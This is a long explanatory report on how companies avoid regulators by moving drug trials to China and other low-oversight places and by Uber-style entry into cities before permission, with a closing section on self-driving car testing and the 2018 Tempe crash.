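Inspections are supposed to make up for some of this, but they have always been rare. In 2010 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, examined the drugs the FDA had approved in fiscal year 2008. Eighty per cent of the approved applications contained data from foreign trials, and 78% of the subjects had enrolled at foreign sites. The FDA inspected 0.7% of the foreign sites and 1.9% of the American ones. Moving trials abroad was therefore common before China became a major location for them, although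 many of the foreign trials were later-stage trials in Western Europe.

More recent figures are hardly better. Bollyky cites a study of 2,732 FDA inspections of trial conduct between January 2016 and July 2023, of which 2,541 took place in the United States and 20 in China. The number in China is low partly because most trials there have never supported an American application, so the FDA has no reason to inspect them. But the agency also inspected fewer trials in China than in Japan or Europe.

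### How much has moved

China had less than 8% of the world's clinical trials in 2010, but by 2020 it registered more trials a year than the United States, according to *From Free Rider to Innovator* (Barwick, Xia and Xia, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. For China's share in 2024, Bollyky uses a figure of about 30% of new trials, while the FDA gave 39% of registered trials in an August 2026 webinar. The two figures presumably come from different databases and counting rules. The FDA also says that China overtook the United States in Phase 1 trials in 2021 and that the American share of those trials has fallen by roughly 10% since 2015.

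These numbers don't measure how many trials have left the United States, because they include Chinese companies testing their own drugs in China. Chinese firms account for 88% of the growth in Chinese trials after 2015, according to Stanford SCCEI's *China Is Now a Global Drug Innovation Powerhouse*, which summarizes a paper by Barwick and colleagues. American companies still run most of their Phase 1 trials at home, though they now start more of them in Australia or China than they used to.

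American companies buy the rights to many Chinese drugs. By the time these drugs reach the FDA, their first human trials are already over, so the agency has missed the early stage, just as it does when an American company runs its first trials abroad.

### Whether quick approval is the cause

Barwick and colleagues found that a change in health insurance mattered far more to the growth in China's drug trials than faster reviews did. Before 2016, Chinese national insurance mainly covered generic drugs, and patients paid the full price of newer ones. The government then began to negotiate prices with manufacturers each year and to insure nearly the whole population for the drugs it accepted. Cancer drugs on the list became 66% cheaper on average, but patients bought so much more of them that the manufacturers' revenue rose by 500%. Because a new cancer drug could now earn much more in China,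 companies had reason to test more of them.

The economists checked this by comparing diseases. Trials grew most for the diseases where insurance coverage had expanded most, and did not increase systematically for diseases the reform never covered. China had 1,004 more cancer trials in 2024 than in 2016, and they attributed about 439 of these, or roughly 43%, to the insurance reform. They attributed another 24% to growing scientific knowledge and the arrival of researchers from the United States. Industrial subsidies, China's adoption of international trial standards, and a 2015 reform that cleared a backlog of trial applications together explained less than 1%.

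That is strong evidence against the idea that quick approvals alone drew the trials to China. However, this breakdown leaves roughly a third of the growth in cancer trials unexplained, and the rest may also have depended on faster approval. If companies had still faced queues of several years, insurance might have given them a reason to run hundreds more trials but no way to start them. A method that assigns each cause a separate share of the growth can undercount a cause that works mainly by enabling the others.

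The study's question also differs from the one facing an American company, which must decide where to hold its first trial and may have no plans to sell in China. Former FDA officials say that such companies do go abroad for speed, but that the FDA's review seldom causes their delays at home. Harpreet Singh, who directed a cancer division at the agency, told BioSpace that the major delays occur at trial sites, where hospitals take a long time to prepare and review boards add their own demands. She now works for a company that runs trials for drug firms and often places them in Australia or Europe, so she knows the choice well, but her employer profits from it.

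Another executive in the same article, Dave Penake of Saol Therapeutics, thought a single central review board could save 6 to 12 months. He also complained that the United States requires some laboratory and animal data before the first dose that other countries don't ask for until Phase 2. That requirement is part of the approval regime, though it is separate from the FDA's 30-day review. American requirements probably do push some trials abroad, but mostly through the work needed before that review and through hospital procedures the FDA doesn't control, so shortening the review itself would bring few of them back.

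### The approval that stays in place

FDA approval works as a market access rule because companies need it to sell a drug in the United States, wherever they tested it. The best-known test of this rule came in 2022 with sintilimab, a Chinese lung cancer drug. Its developer, Innovent Biologics, and the American company Eli Lilly applied for approval based on a trial of 397 patients, all in China.

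The trial compared sintilimab plus chemotherapy with chemotherapy alone, and mainly measured how long patients lived before their cancer grew. American doctors were already giving many such patients pembrolizumab (Keytruda), a similar drug shown to extend their lives. In February 2022 the FDA's outside advisers voted 14 to 1 that the companies should run further trials relevant to American patients before approval. The FDA refused approval in March and recommended a trial in several countries to compare sintilimab with the standard treatment and measure survival.

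Lilly had said it would charge about 40% less for sintilimab than its competitors charged for their drugs, so the FDA's refusal may have kept a cheaper drug from American patients. The FDA doesn't reject every application that relies on Asian trials. In 2023 it approved toripalimab, a Chinese drug of the same type, for a rare cancer of the upper throat that had no approved treatment in the United States. The location of sintilimab's trial counted against it partly because the trial compared the drug with a treatment that was out of date in the United States.

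A more recent refusal shows that the FDA can still block a drug's sale in the United States when part of the trial took place in Western countries. Ivonescimab, another lung cancer drug from China, went on sale there in 2024. Robbins reported in *US FDA rejects closely watched lung cancer drug from China* that its American licensee, Summit Therapeutics, disclosed the FDA's rejection on 15 November 2026. About 62% of the trial's patients were Asian and 38% Western, according to the Greek business newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος in *FDA* (2026), and some analysts wondered whether this mix had influenced the decision.

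The FDA's stated reason was the evidence on survival. Patients on ivonescimab and chemotherapy typically went 6.8 months before their cancer grew, against 4.4 months for those on chemotherapy and a placebo. They typically lived 16.8 months against 14.0, but City News Service's *US Setback Fails to Derail Akeso's Global Ambitions for Cancer Drug* gives a p-value of 0.057 for that difference. If the drug had no effect on survival, a difference at least this large would turn up in nearly 6% of such trials, and the usual limit is 5%. If the drug extends lives, the agency's caution is harming American patients. Either way, Chinese approval two and a half years earlier has not let the company sell the drug in the United States.

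A company can move a Phase 1 trial abroad at little risk to its American sales, because it will need to run larger trials later anyway. Moving the decisive Phase 3 trial to a single foreign country is much riskier. In both cases, American patients who buy the drug keep most of their protection.

### Deaths in Chinese gene therapy trials

In the summer of 2026, reports emerged of three deaths in Chinese trials of gene therapies, which treat disease by adding or changing genetic material in a patient's cells. The first was a six-year-old girl with Snijders Blok-Campeau syndrome, a rare disorder that affects development and speech. Doctors at Xinhua Hospital in Shanghai injected a gene-editing treatment into her spinal fluid, and she died seven days later of a severe immune reaction. Most accounts date the treatment to March 2025. Her death became public only in July 2026, through an investigation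 by the journal *Science* and Retraction Watch (2026), a site that reports on problems in research.

A month before the trial, the researchers received a report that the therapy had caused lasting liver damage in primates, according to El Español's *La muerte de dos niños en ensayos clínicos lastra la reputación* (2026). They later published their animal work in *Nature* without mentioning that a child had died. McCarthy (2026) reported in *Girl’s undisclosed death in gene-editing trial raises red flags* that the university had opened an inquiry, and Retraction Watch found that *Nature* was investigating the paper.

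The second death was of a boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease, in August 2025, after he received a high dose of HuidaGene's gene-editing therapy. The company disclosed his death a year later, after an investigation by the news site STAT. It says the hospital's ethics and oversight bodies received a report on time. In the third case, RiboX announced in August 2026 that a patient with systemic sclerosis, an autoimmune disease, had died after receiving its therapy. BioSpace's *Lawmakers urge FDA to enact new China policies* describes all three deaths.

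The Caixin article *基因编辑患儿死亡事件引美方关注* (2026) reports that all three trials were investigator-initiated, so China's national drug regulator did not have to approve them. They were Chinese projects with Chinese patients, and no American company had moved them to China to escape the FDA. They are evidence about the lighter rules a relocating company could use, but not about how often relocation leads to deaths.

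FDA review doesn't prevent every such death either. Eighteen-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial in Pennsylvania in 1999, and high doses of the type of virus that HuidaGene used have killed patients in several countries. The delay in disclosure is the more important difference, because people can't correct a harm they don't know about. Under an American IND, a company must tell the FDA within seven days of learning about an unexpected death that the drug may have caused, and the agency can then halt that trial and look at similar ones. The public didn't learn of the girl's death for sixteen months.

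China tightened its rules for these trials in May 2026, before the deaths became public. The new rules include national registration. If China enforces them well, companies will gain less by going there for lighter supervision.

### The FDA's response

The deaths led members of Congress to demand that the FDA reject Chinese data unless it had recently inspected the trial site. In September four senior FDA officials replied with an editorial, which BioSpace reported along with an interview. The officials wrote that companies relying on sites the FDA has been unable to inspect should "think again". The agency says it has added inspectors in its China office and elsewhere, and it plans to use more remote checks, publish more of its findings and ask companies earlier where their foreign data came from.

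An inspector still needs the host country's cooperation. In November the House Select Committee on the CCP's *FDA Blocked from Inspecting Clinical Trial Site at a Chinese Military Hospital* (2026) publicised a case in which the FDA could not enter a trial site. The committee had an interest in doing so, because its chairman wants tighter limits on Chinese data and its job is to investigate the Chinese Communist Party. However, 21 CFR 312.120 already gives the FDA grounds to refuse data that it can't check.

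How strict would the FDA have to be to change a company's decision? Suppose a small company spends $1 million a month to stay in business. A first trial at home takes 14 months and costs a further $3 million, or $17 million in all. In China it takes 7 months and costs $2 million plus $0.5 million to set up, or $9.5 million in all. If the FDA refuses the Chinese results, the company must start again at home and spend another $17 million. With p as the chance of refusal, going to China is cheaper on average if

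9.5 + 17p < 17,

which is true for any p below about 44%. These numbers are invented, and even a rejected trial would teach the company something about its drug. They suggest that occasional refusals won't keep companies at home, while a firm rule against data from uninspected sites might.

The United States has also responded by trying to make trials at home quicker. On 22 June 2026 HHS announced Operation TrialBlazer, a set of reforms meant to cut up to a year from early drug development. The FDA's main project under it is the Expedited IND Pilot. Each participating company works with an outside research institution experienced in preparing applications, such as a university hospital. The company can send the FDA each part of its application when that part is ready and get comments straight away, instead of presenting nearly everything at one meeting. The review board is supposed to examine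 the trial plan at the same time as the FDA.

The pilot keeps the 30-day review and the legal standards for safety, so it is meant to save time by finding problems earlier. Patients could be as well protected as before, though somewhat less so if the outside institution mainly helps companies argue for submitting less data.

The pilot is also small. Mondaq reported that the FDA expects to choose eight to ten pairs of companies and institutions. Applications closed on 30 October 2026, and the agency aims to choose by 18 December. In November the acting commissioner, Kyle Diamantas, spoke of significant interest, according to RAPS's *Acting FDA commissioner touts strong interest in early-stage trial pilot*, but the FDA had apparently not named the participants by early December. By then Diamantas had left the post and Sara Brenner was acting commissioner for the second time, as Gardner (2026)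 reported in *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner*. Bollyky noted in July that the two FDA centres that review drugs and biological medicines had 18% and 16% fewer staff than at the start of fiscal year 2025, which could make it hard to deliver comments quickly.

A more far-reaching proposal, described in the opinion article on BioSpace, would halve the fee for a new-drug application if the drug's development included a Phase 1 trial based in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. This would save a company about $2.3 million. The proposal is part of a package of FDA fees that Congress would have to renew. Only about one drug in ten that enters trials reaches the market, so the expected saving at the start is perhaps $230,000, compared with $7.5 million from a successful Chinese trial in the invented example. Small companies, which have the most reason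 to hurry, can already get the fee waived on their first application.

In a report on the FDA's 2027 budget, members of the House floated a ban on using Chinese data to support an IND. They also told the agency to reduce its requirements and study a notification scheme like Australia's. Neither idea had become law by early December. A ban would close one route, but a doctor who has led trials predicts in the BioSpace article that much of the work would move to Europe. American companies face separate limits on dealing with Chinese biotech firms. The Treasury proposed in October to bar certain American investments in them, according to The Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026).

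Moving trials abroad has begun to change the rules in the United States, including for companies that never considered leaving. Quicker comments from the FDA would let these companies start trials sooner without necessarily reducing the evidence. An Australian-style scheme would remove the FDA's advance review for the trials it covered and leave ethics committees to find any problems. Australia has used that approach for decades, so it is a serious option, but protection would depend on how good the committees are.

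### Patients who travel for unapproved treatment

A company that tests a drug in Melbourne usually wants to sell it in America later, so it has a reason to keep records that the FDA will accept. A clinic that sells an unapproved treatment to foreign visitors lacks that reason, because its patients travel to it and the market access rules in their home countries have little effect on it.

Próspera, a semi-autonomous business zone on the Honduran island of Roatán, lets companies in regulated industries follow the rules of one of several dozen approved countries or propose their own. They can therefore choose another country's rules without moving there. They must carry insurance, and liability replaces much of the advance approval. Minicircle, an American start-up, has sold a gene therapy in Próspera for around $25,000. The therapy, which the FDA has not approved, is meant to increase follistatin,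 a protein that promotes muscle growth.

The zone's legal position is weak. The Honduran Congress repealed the law behind such zones in April 2022, and the country's Supreme Court declared them unconstitutional in September 2024. Próspera argues that an investment treaty and earlier guarantees protect it. It has claimed nearly $11 billion from Honduras in international arbitration, and in February 2025 the tribunal rejected an early objection that the company should have gone to the Honduran courts first. The zone was still operating in 2025, three years after the repeal, even though the government openly wanted to close it.

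Montana has tried something similar within the United States. A 2023 state law allows manufacturers to offer patients drugs that have passed only Phase 1, whether or not the patients are dying. A second law, in 2025, created licences for clinics that provide such treatments and requires the clinics to spend 2% of their net profits on access for Montana residents. Passing Phase 1 shows that a small group tolerated the drug, but gives little evidence about whether it works or has rarer side effects.

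Federal law still applies in Montana, and it generally forbids companies from shipping unapproved drugs across state lines for sale. The federal "right to try" law of 2018 makes an exception only for patients with life-threatening conditions who have run out of approved options. A Montana licence makes a clinic legal under state law, but the FDA can still act against the manufacturer. Unless a manufacturer makes and sells everything within Montana, it depends largely on federal officials choosing not to act, and even then they might be able to.

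Travel and high prices keep the number of patients down for now, which limits the harm a bad treatment could do. But the FDA has not reviewed the treatments these patients receive, and most of the patients are not in a controlled trial. If a treatment injures one patient in fifty several months after they fly home, the clinic and its later patients may never find out.

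## Ride-hailing companies that entered cities before permission

Uber, Lyft and their competitors often carried passengers without the licences that local officials said they needed. A drug company can avoid FDA oversight during a trial by running it in Melbourne, but ride-hailing companies had to operate in the cities they served, where any inspector could stop them. The companies were betting that officials would act slowly and that, by the time they did, the service would have too many customers to ban.

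### What taxi licences were for

A passenger getting into a stranger's car can't tell whether the driver has a criminal record, whether the brakes work or whether an insurer will pay after a crash. Most large cities therefore require taxi drivers and owners to hold licences. Before a driver can carry passengers, the city typically checks the driver's record, inspects the car and requires proof of commercial insurance. It often sets the fare too, so a driver can't double the price when it rains.

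Many cities also limit the number of taxis. New York froze its number in 1937 and still had fewer than 14,000 yellow cabs in 2014, when a medallion, the transferable licence to run one, cost about $1 million. A limit can hold down traffic and protect drivers' earnings, but passengers wait longer, and medallion owners will fight to keep it. Someone who wanted to run a cab in New York had to wait for an owner to sell, and that wait gave the city no information about safety. A company that ignored taxi licensing therefore avoided both the safety checks and the limit on numbers, and the case for the checks was much stronger than the case for the limit.

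In California, cities license taxis, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) licenses limousines and other cars that passengers book in advance. Limousine companies had to show the CPUC that they were insured, test drivers for drugs before hiring them, and enrol them in a state programme that notifies employers when a driver's record changes.

### San Francisco, 2010 to 2013

Uber, then called UberCab, opened in San Francisco on 31 May 2010, according to *Uber’s Founding* by its co-founder Kalanick (2010). Customers used a phone to summon a limousine with a professional driver. In October the California Public Utilities Commission and the city's transport agency ordered the company to stop. Techdirt's *Company Making Cab/Limo Rides More Efficient Ordered To Stop* (2010) explained that limousine passengers were supposed to book ahead, while UberCab let them call a car on the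 spot. According to VentureBeat, the officials also objected that the company had no carrier permit and charged by the mile.

Uber dropped "Cab" from its name and kept operating. Its chief executive, Ryan Graves, told VentureBeat that the company was only "facilitating a connection" between passengers and drivers who already had state licences. Uber was trying to be reclassified as a technology company, which needs no carrier permit. The argument was reasonable in 2010, when the drivers were professionals.

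The argument weakened in 2012, when Lyft and SideCar began to arrange rides with ordinary people in their own cars and called the payments voluntary. In August the CPUC ordered both companies to stop, but they were still operating in October (Claims Journal, 2012). In November the CPUC (2012) fined Lyft, SideCar and Uber $20,000 each, a small sum for companies with venture capital, for operating without the required insurance records and driver checks.

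Until April 2013, Uber avoided using unlicensed drivers because they risked fines or criminal charges. That month, Uber (2013) announced in a white paper that if a competitor ran a service with unlicensed drivers for 30 days without direct enforcement, it would treat this as "tacit approval" and start its own. A regulator who took more than a month to deal with a small company would therefore soon have to deal with Uber, a larger one, as well. Uber described Lyft and SideCar as betting that regulators could not act "in time to stop them before they have a critical mass of consumer support".

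By then the CPUC had stopped trying to shut the companies down. It had begun writing new rules in December 2012, and in early 2013 it had signed agreements that let all three operate in the meantime. Los Angeles ordered them to stop anyway, apparently in conflict with those agreements, as reported in Adweek's *Los Angeles Latest to Slap Ride-Sharing Apps With Cease-and-Desist Letters*.

On 19 September 2013, the commissioners of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) unanimously approved the country's first state rules for ride-hailing, according to The Next Web's *California becomes first state to regulate ride-sharing services* (2013). In the CPUC's *Decision Adopting Rules and Regulations to Protect Public Safety* (2013), they rejected the claim that Uber was just an app. Uber had compared itself to Google PowerMeter, which showed households their electricity use without making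 Google an electricity company. The commissioners replied that Google took no money from the households, while Uber collected the fare and kept a share. They also rejected the argument about voluntary payments, because even a free ride counted as paid transport if the business gained from it, and cited a 1965 case about a skating rink that wanted to transport customers to its door.

The commissioners then created a new category, the transportation network company, instead of holding the companies to the existing rules for carriers. It covers firms that use an app to connect passengers with people driving their own cars. Only the company, not each driver, needs a permit. The company must check its drivers' criminal records, train them, ban drugs and alcohol, and carry insurance. San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, had objected in its *Comments to the Proposed Decision Adopting Rules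 and Regulations* (2013) that this arrangement left the companies to enforce critical safety rules on themselves.

The new rules soon proved to have a gap in insurance. On New Year's Eve 2013, an Uber driver killed a six-year-old girl in San Francisco, and Uber denied responsibility because he was between fares. In 2014 California passed a law that required insurance from the moment a driver opens the app. The state could still correct a detail of the business after legalising it, but the correction came after the girl's death.

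As with the banks' conduits, slow detection was not to blame, because officials objected to Uber within five months of its launch. The new category came almost three years after the first orders and legalised a riskier service than the one those orders were meant to stop. In 2016 Uber again started without a permit when it began testing self-driving cars in the city.

### Growing too big to ban

*Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (Pollman and Barry, 2017) uses its title term for a line of business in which changing the law is a significant part of the plan. A regulatory entrepreneur doesn't need the law to change on paper if officials stop enforcing it.

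An earlier draft, Barry and Pollman (2016), describes how companies bring this about. A company starts operating under the most favourable reading of the law it can find, without worrying much about whether a court would agree. Then it spends investors' money to grow. Uber, for example, lost money on some rides to win customers who would be annoyed if it disappeared. It usually kept 20% of the fare, but at one point it cut fares in San Francisco and Los Angeles by a quarter and kept paying drivers their share of the old fare. On a ride that used to cost $20, the passenger now paid $15 and the driver still received $16, so Uber lost $1 instead of earning $4.

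When officials act against the company, it asks those customers for help. After Virginia's motor vehicle department ordered Uber to stop, Uber sent its users the contact details of the official involved, and hundreds emailed him. Uber also hired lobbyists. Within 48 hours the state's transport secretary had told the department to leave Uber's drivers alone, and Uber received a temporary permit some weeks later.

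In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the annual growth of ride-hailing companies to 1%, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Uber Took Manhattan* (2017). Uber added a "de Blasio" button to its app that showed a 25-minute wait for a car, and City Hall received more than 20,000 emails in five days. The city dropped the plan.

In the invented example at the start of this report, the authorities always needed 18 months to close a route. For a regulatory entrepreneur, the closing lag depends on how fast the company grows. Suppose a service starts with 1,000 users and doubles every two months, in a city whose council would not dare to ban a service with more than 30,000. After eight months the service has 16,000 users, and the council can still ban it. If the council waits another four months, the service will have 64,000 users and the route will be permanent.

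Barry and Pollman think the strategy works best when users are numerous, easy to reach by phone and include some wealthy people, when the penalty is only a fine, and when the rule is local. In some states, running an unlicensed money-transfer business is a felony, so mobile-payment start-ups have been more cautious. Courts are also harder to sway than politicians. Napster and the television-streaming company Aereo had devoted users, but both lost under federal copyright law.

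This is less clearly an abuse of politics than it may seem. Taxi limits greatly benefited a few medallion owners and slightly harmed each of many passengers, who had never organised against the limits until Uber organised them. *Lawbreaking as Lawmaking* (2024) finds overlooked opportunities for democratic feedback in this kind of conduct. But a company mobilises people only for causes that suit it, and nobody sent alerts to the pedestrians and bus passengers who might have wanted fewer cars.

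### Austin and the Texas legislature

In December 2015 the city council of Austin, Texas, required ride-hailing companies to run fingerprint background checks on drivers. Uber and Lyft already ran background checks using drivers' names and thought that was enough. They forced a referendum, spent more than $8 million on it and lost in May 2016, with about 56% of voters against them. Both companies left the city two days later.

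Smaller services, including a non-profit called RideAustin, took Uber and Lyft's place and fingerprinted their drivers, so the rule was at least workable. It lasted a year, until Texas adopted a statewide law in May 2017 that required no fingerprints and took away cities' power to regulate ride-hailing. Uber and Lyft returned the day the governor signed it.

Although the rides had to take place in Austin, the companies could take the decision about them to a friendlier state legislature. This form of jurisdiction shopping worked across most of the country, where some forty states overrode at least part of their cities' authority. *Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption*, by Collier, Dubal and Carter, describes a common result in which taxis stayed under the old rules while the newcomers received lighter ones.

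### Hiding from inspectors

Companies that enter a market before getting permission normally do so openly, but Uber did not always. In December 2014 it began service in Portland, Oregon, without the city's approval. When inspectors tried to order rides so that they could fine the drivers, some saw cars on the app that didn't exist or had their requests cancelled.

In March 2017 the *New York Times* revealed that Uber had a program called Greyball, which showed selected people a false version of the app. Uber's staff identified likely inspectors by checking who opened the app near government offices, whose credit cards came from a police credit union, and who used the cheap phones that agencies tended to buy. Uber said that the program also protected drivers from violence and from competitors' tricks, but it promised to stop using it against regulators. Portland had legalised Uber's service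 in 2015, almost two years before it learned of the deception.

The Uber Files, a leak of more than 124,000 company records from 2013 to 2017, showed that Uber had concealed data from authorities in other countries. Mark MacGann, formerly Uber's chief lobbyist in Europe, gave the records to the *Guardian*, which published its findings with other news organisations in July 2022. Managers used a "kill switch" at least twelve times, in countries including France, the Netherlands and India, to cut an office's computers off from the company's data when police or tax officials raided it. Uber's new management said it would not excuse the company's past behaviour, and a spokeswoman for Kalanick denied that he had authorised any obstruction of justice.

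Concealment, like popularity, lengthens the time regulators take to close a loophole, but it does so by depriving even a determined authority of evidence. It also weakens the usual defence of entry before permission, which is that the public and its officials can watch a new service and judge it.

### Places where the rules held

Uber started in Copenhagen in November 2014 with UberPop, its European service using unlicensed drivers. Danish authorities prosecuted the drivers, and courts held that they were running illegal taxis. In 2018 the Supreme Court upheld fines on four of them, the largest of 486,500 kroner (about $75,000). Uber's fares were far too low to make the work worth that risk.

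Denmark's parliament rewrote the taxi law. The new law phased out the limit on the number of taxis but required every car to have a meter, a camera and seat sensors, which helped the tax authorities see when a driver had a passenger. Uber blamed these requirements when it withdrew in April 2017. Danish riders went without the app for almost eight years, until Uber returned in 2025 through a partnership with a licensed taxi company. The heaviest penalties fell on individual drivers.

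In Germany, taxi businesses did most of the enforcement against Uber. German competition law lets a business sue a rival that gains an advantage by breaking the law, so a taxi cooperative could take Uber to court without waiting for officials to act. A Frankfurt court issued a temporary nationwide ban in August 2014 but lifted it a few weeks later because the case wasn't urgent enough. In March 2015 the court banned UberPop nationwide, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each illegal trip. Uber dropped UberPop and continued in several cities with professional drivers.

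The most important European case began in Barcelona, where a taxi association sued Uber in 2014. Uber wanted to be classed as an online service because EU law restricts the permits that countries can demand from online services but leaves countries much freer to regulate local transport. On 20 December 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that UberPop was a transport service. The court reasoned that without the app, the drivers would not have offered these rides and passengers would not have found them. It also noted that Uber set the maximum fare, collected the money and had some control over the cars and drivers.

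California's regulators had reached much the same conclusion four years earlier, for similar reasons. On that basis they wrote easier rules, while several European countries enforced their existing ones. The claim to be a technology company failed in both places, so it can't explain why Uber did so much better in California.

London was different again, because Uber had held a licence there since 2012 and its drivers had private-hire licences. In September 2017 the city's transport authority refused to renew Uber's licence because it found the company not "fit and proper", partly over how it had reported serious crimes and explained Greyball. More than 800,000 people signed a petition supporting Uber, but the company still had to persuade a magistrate. In June 2018, after Uber had admitted failings and changed its management, the magistrate granted it a licence for only 15 months.

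In November 2019 the authority again refused Uber a licence, because unauthorised drivers had put their own photographs on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers on at least 14,000 trips. Uber tightened its identity checks, and a magistrate gave it another 18 months in 2020. It never had to stop operating, because the law let it continue during appeals. But the short licences forced the company to come back and show what it had fixed, which gave the city some time to correct problems after Uber had entered. Cohen (2018) noted that many other cities that had put few obstacles in Uber's way were already trying to rein it in.

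The places where rules held shared several features that Austin lacked. In Denmark and Germany the rule was national, so Uber had no higher legislature within the country to turn to. Courts, where petitions have little influence, made many of the key decisions. Penalties grew with the number of drivers or trips, whereas the CPUC's fine was $20,000 regardless of how many rides a company had sold. Germany also acted within about a year, before many people had come to depend on UberPop. These explanations overlap, and there are too few cases to tell which mattered most.

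### What riders gained

Places with strict rules gave up a service that riders valued. In 2016 Peter Cohen and four other economists, some of whom worked at Uber, estimated that American riders gained about $6.8 billion in 2015 from UberX, the company's cheaper service with non-professional drivers. For every dollar riders spent, the economists estimated, they would have been willing to pay another $1.60. Uber raised its prices in steps when demand was high, so two people could open the app in nearly identical conditions and see different fares. The economists used these differences to measure how many riders turned down a ride at each price.

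Some of the gain went to people whom taxis had served badly. Anne Brown, then at UCLA, found in 2018 that black riders in Los Angeles waited 6 to 15 minutes longer for a taxi than white riders. With ride-hailing, the difference was under two minutes. If California had kept the services closed for three years while it studied them, riders would have gone without these gains during that time.

### Evidence that came late

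Few experts predicted harm to bystanders. In 2014 a University of Chicago survey asked 43 leading economists whether letting Uber and Lyft compete with taxis under equal safety and insurance requirements would benefit consumers. All who answered said it would, and none mentioned harm to other people.

In *The Cost of Convenience*, Barrios, Hochberg and Yi (2020) examined whether ride-hailing increased road deaths. Using data from 2001 to 2016, they compared changes in fatal accidents in American cities after Uber or Lyft arrived with changes in places the services had not yet reached, adjusting for each city's earlier trend, population and income. Fatal accidents and deaths rose by about 3% after ride-hailing arrived, among pedestrians as well as people in cars. Based on the approximately 33,000 US road deaths in 2010, that would mean roughly 1,000 more a year.

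More driving could explain the increase in accidents. Drivers cruise between fares, and in one survey only 39% of respondents would otherwise have driven, shared a car or taken a taxi. The rest would have used trains, cycled, walked or stayed at home. Barrios and colleagues found more miles driven, more delay and 3% more new car registrations. The accident data did not show whether a ride-hailing car was involved, but the increase was concentrated among the newer four-door cars that the companies accept. City Observatory remained sceptical in *Unsafe Uber?*, even after the economists revised their 2018 first draft.

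Michael Anderson and Lucas Davis reached the opposite conclusion in 2021. Uber gave them its records of monthly activity in each census tract, a neighbourhood of a few thousand people. They found that the date of Uber's arrival explained less than 3% of the variation in how much people used ride-hailing, because a service can be available in a whole city but busy in only a few districts. Their results were inconsistent when they used arrival dates, but with Uber's records they found that ride-hailing had cut alcohol-related road deaths by 6.1% and all road deaths by 4.0%, mostly at night and at weekends.

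Their measure of ride-hailing is clearly better, but people use Uber more in neighbourhoods that are changing in other ways, and some of those changes could also make roads safer. The effect on deaths therefore remains uncertain more than a decade after the launch in San Francisco. A longer wait for approval would not have settled it, since nobody can measure a 3% change in road deaths from a small trial. Regulators might have got an answer much sooner if they had let the companies into a few cities at a time and required them to share their trip records.

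The evidence on traffic is clearer, but it also came late. Gregory Erhardt and colleagues reported in 2019 that weekday traffic delays in San Francisco grew by 62% between 2010 and 2016, and estimated from a model of the city's traffic that they would have grown by only 22% without ride-hailing. The companies had not released their trip data, so the study relied on records other researchers had collected by repeatedly querying the apps.

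New York had tried to act on congestion in 2015, when the evidence was weak. The city dropped the mayor's plan and then commissioned a study, which concluded in January 2016 that ride-hailing was not the main reason traffic had slowed. The number of for-hire vehicles, not counting yellow cabs, rose from about 63,000 in 2015 to more than 100,000 in 2018, and average speeds in central Manhattan fell from about 9 miles an hour in 2010 to about 7.

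In August 2018 New York's city council stopped new for-hire vehicle licences for a year, except for wheelchair-accessible cars, and the city later extended the freeze. Uber again asked its users to protest, but this time it lost. Several indebted taxi and hired-car drivers had killed themselves that year, and many ride-hailing drivers also wanted less competition. Uber had arrived in the city seven years before the vote, and the freeze did not affect cars already on the road. Drivers without their own vehicle licence now had to rent a car from someone who had one, much as earlier drivers had rented medallions.

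## Self-driving cars and the choice of state

A company that is only testing a self-driving car can do so in any state, whereas Uber had to sell taxi rides where its passengers were. If one state demands a permit, the company can move its cars to a state that doesn't. American law makes this easy because the federal government regulates how companies build cars but lets each state decide who and what may drive on its roads.

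### Federal standards and state permits

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets safety standards for new cars, covering parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. Manufacturers certify that their own cars meet the standards and can sell them without NHTSA's prior approval. NHTSA can investigate afterwards and order a recall.

None of the standards covers how well a computer drives. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, examined these rules after a fatal crash in 2018. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) points out that Uber could fit its own driving system to an ordinary Volvo, and switch off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking, without breaching any federal standard. A car built without a steering wheel or pedals is harder to certify, because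 several standards assume a human driver. A manufacturer that can't meet them has to ask NHTSA for an exemption and wait for the answer.

States control the rest. California has regulated tests since September 2014, and in April 2018 it added rules for cars with nobody inside. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues one permit for testing with an operator in the car, another for testing without one, and a third for public use. A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the CPUC, the commission that legalised ride-hailing in California. In June 2019, 21 states had no rules on testing.

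### A week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began offering rides in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos with an operator behind the wheel. Uber had no testing permit, although one cost only $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*. The DMV told Uber to stop the same day, but Uber carried on. KQED reported Uber's argument that a car needing an operator in the driver's seat did not meet California's definition of an autonomous vehicle. Uber also likened its technology to driver aids already on sale (Reed 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*).

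This was an attempt at reclassification, much like Uber's earlier claim to be a technology company. The wording of the law gave it some support, since it excluded systems that couldn't drive without a human watching. But Uber's reading would require a permit for a company with a nearly finished system and not for one whose system still made frequent mistakes.

On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of all 16 cars. The DMV said it had issued them improperly because Uber had not marked the cars as test vehicles (Thanawala, 2016, *Uber pulls self-driving cars from California roads*). An unregistered car can't legally use any road in the state, so the DMV could stop the tests without first winning the argument about definitions. The next day Uber announced that the cars were going to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey welcomed them.

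Uber therefore took about a day to arrange a way around the permit. Arizona required no application, and its only condition for the driving system was that someone inside or outside the car direct it if necessary. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 but kept testing in Arizona.

### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed 49-year-old Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system to leave emergency braking to the operator. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and had glanced at it 23 times in the previous three minutes. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles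 an hour.

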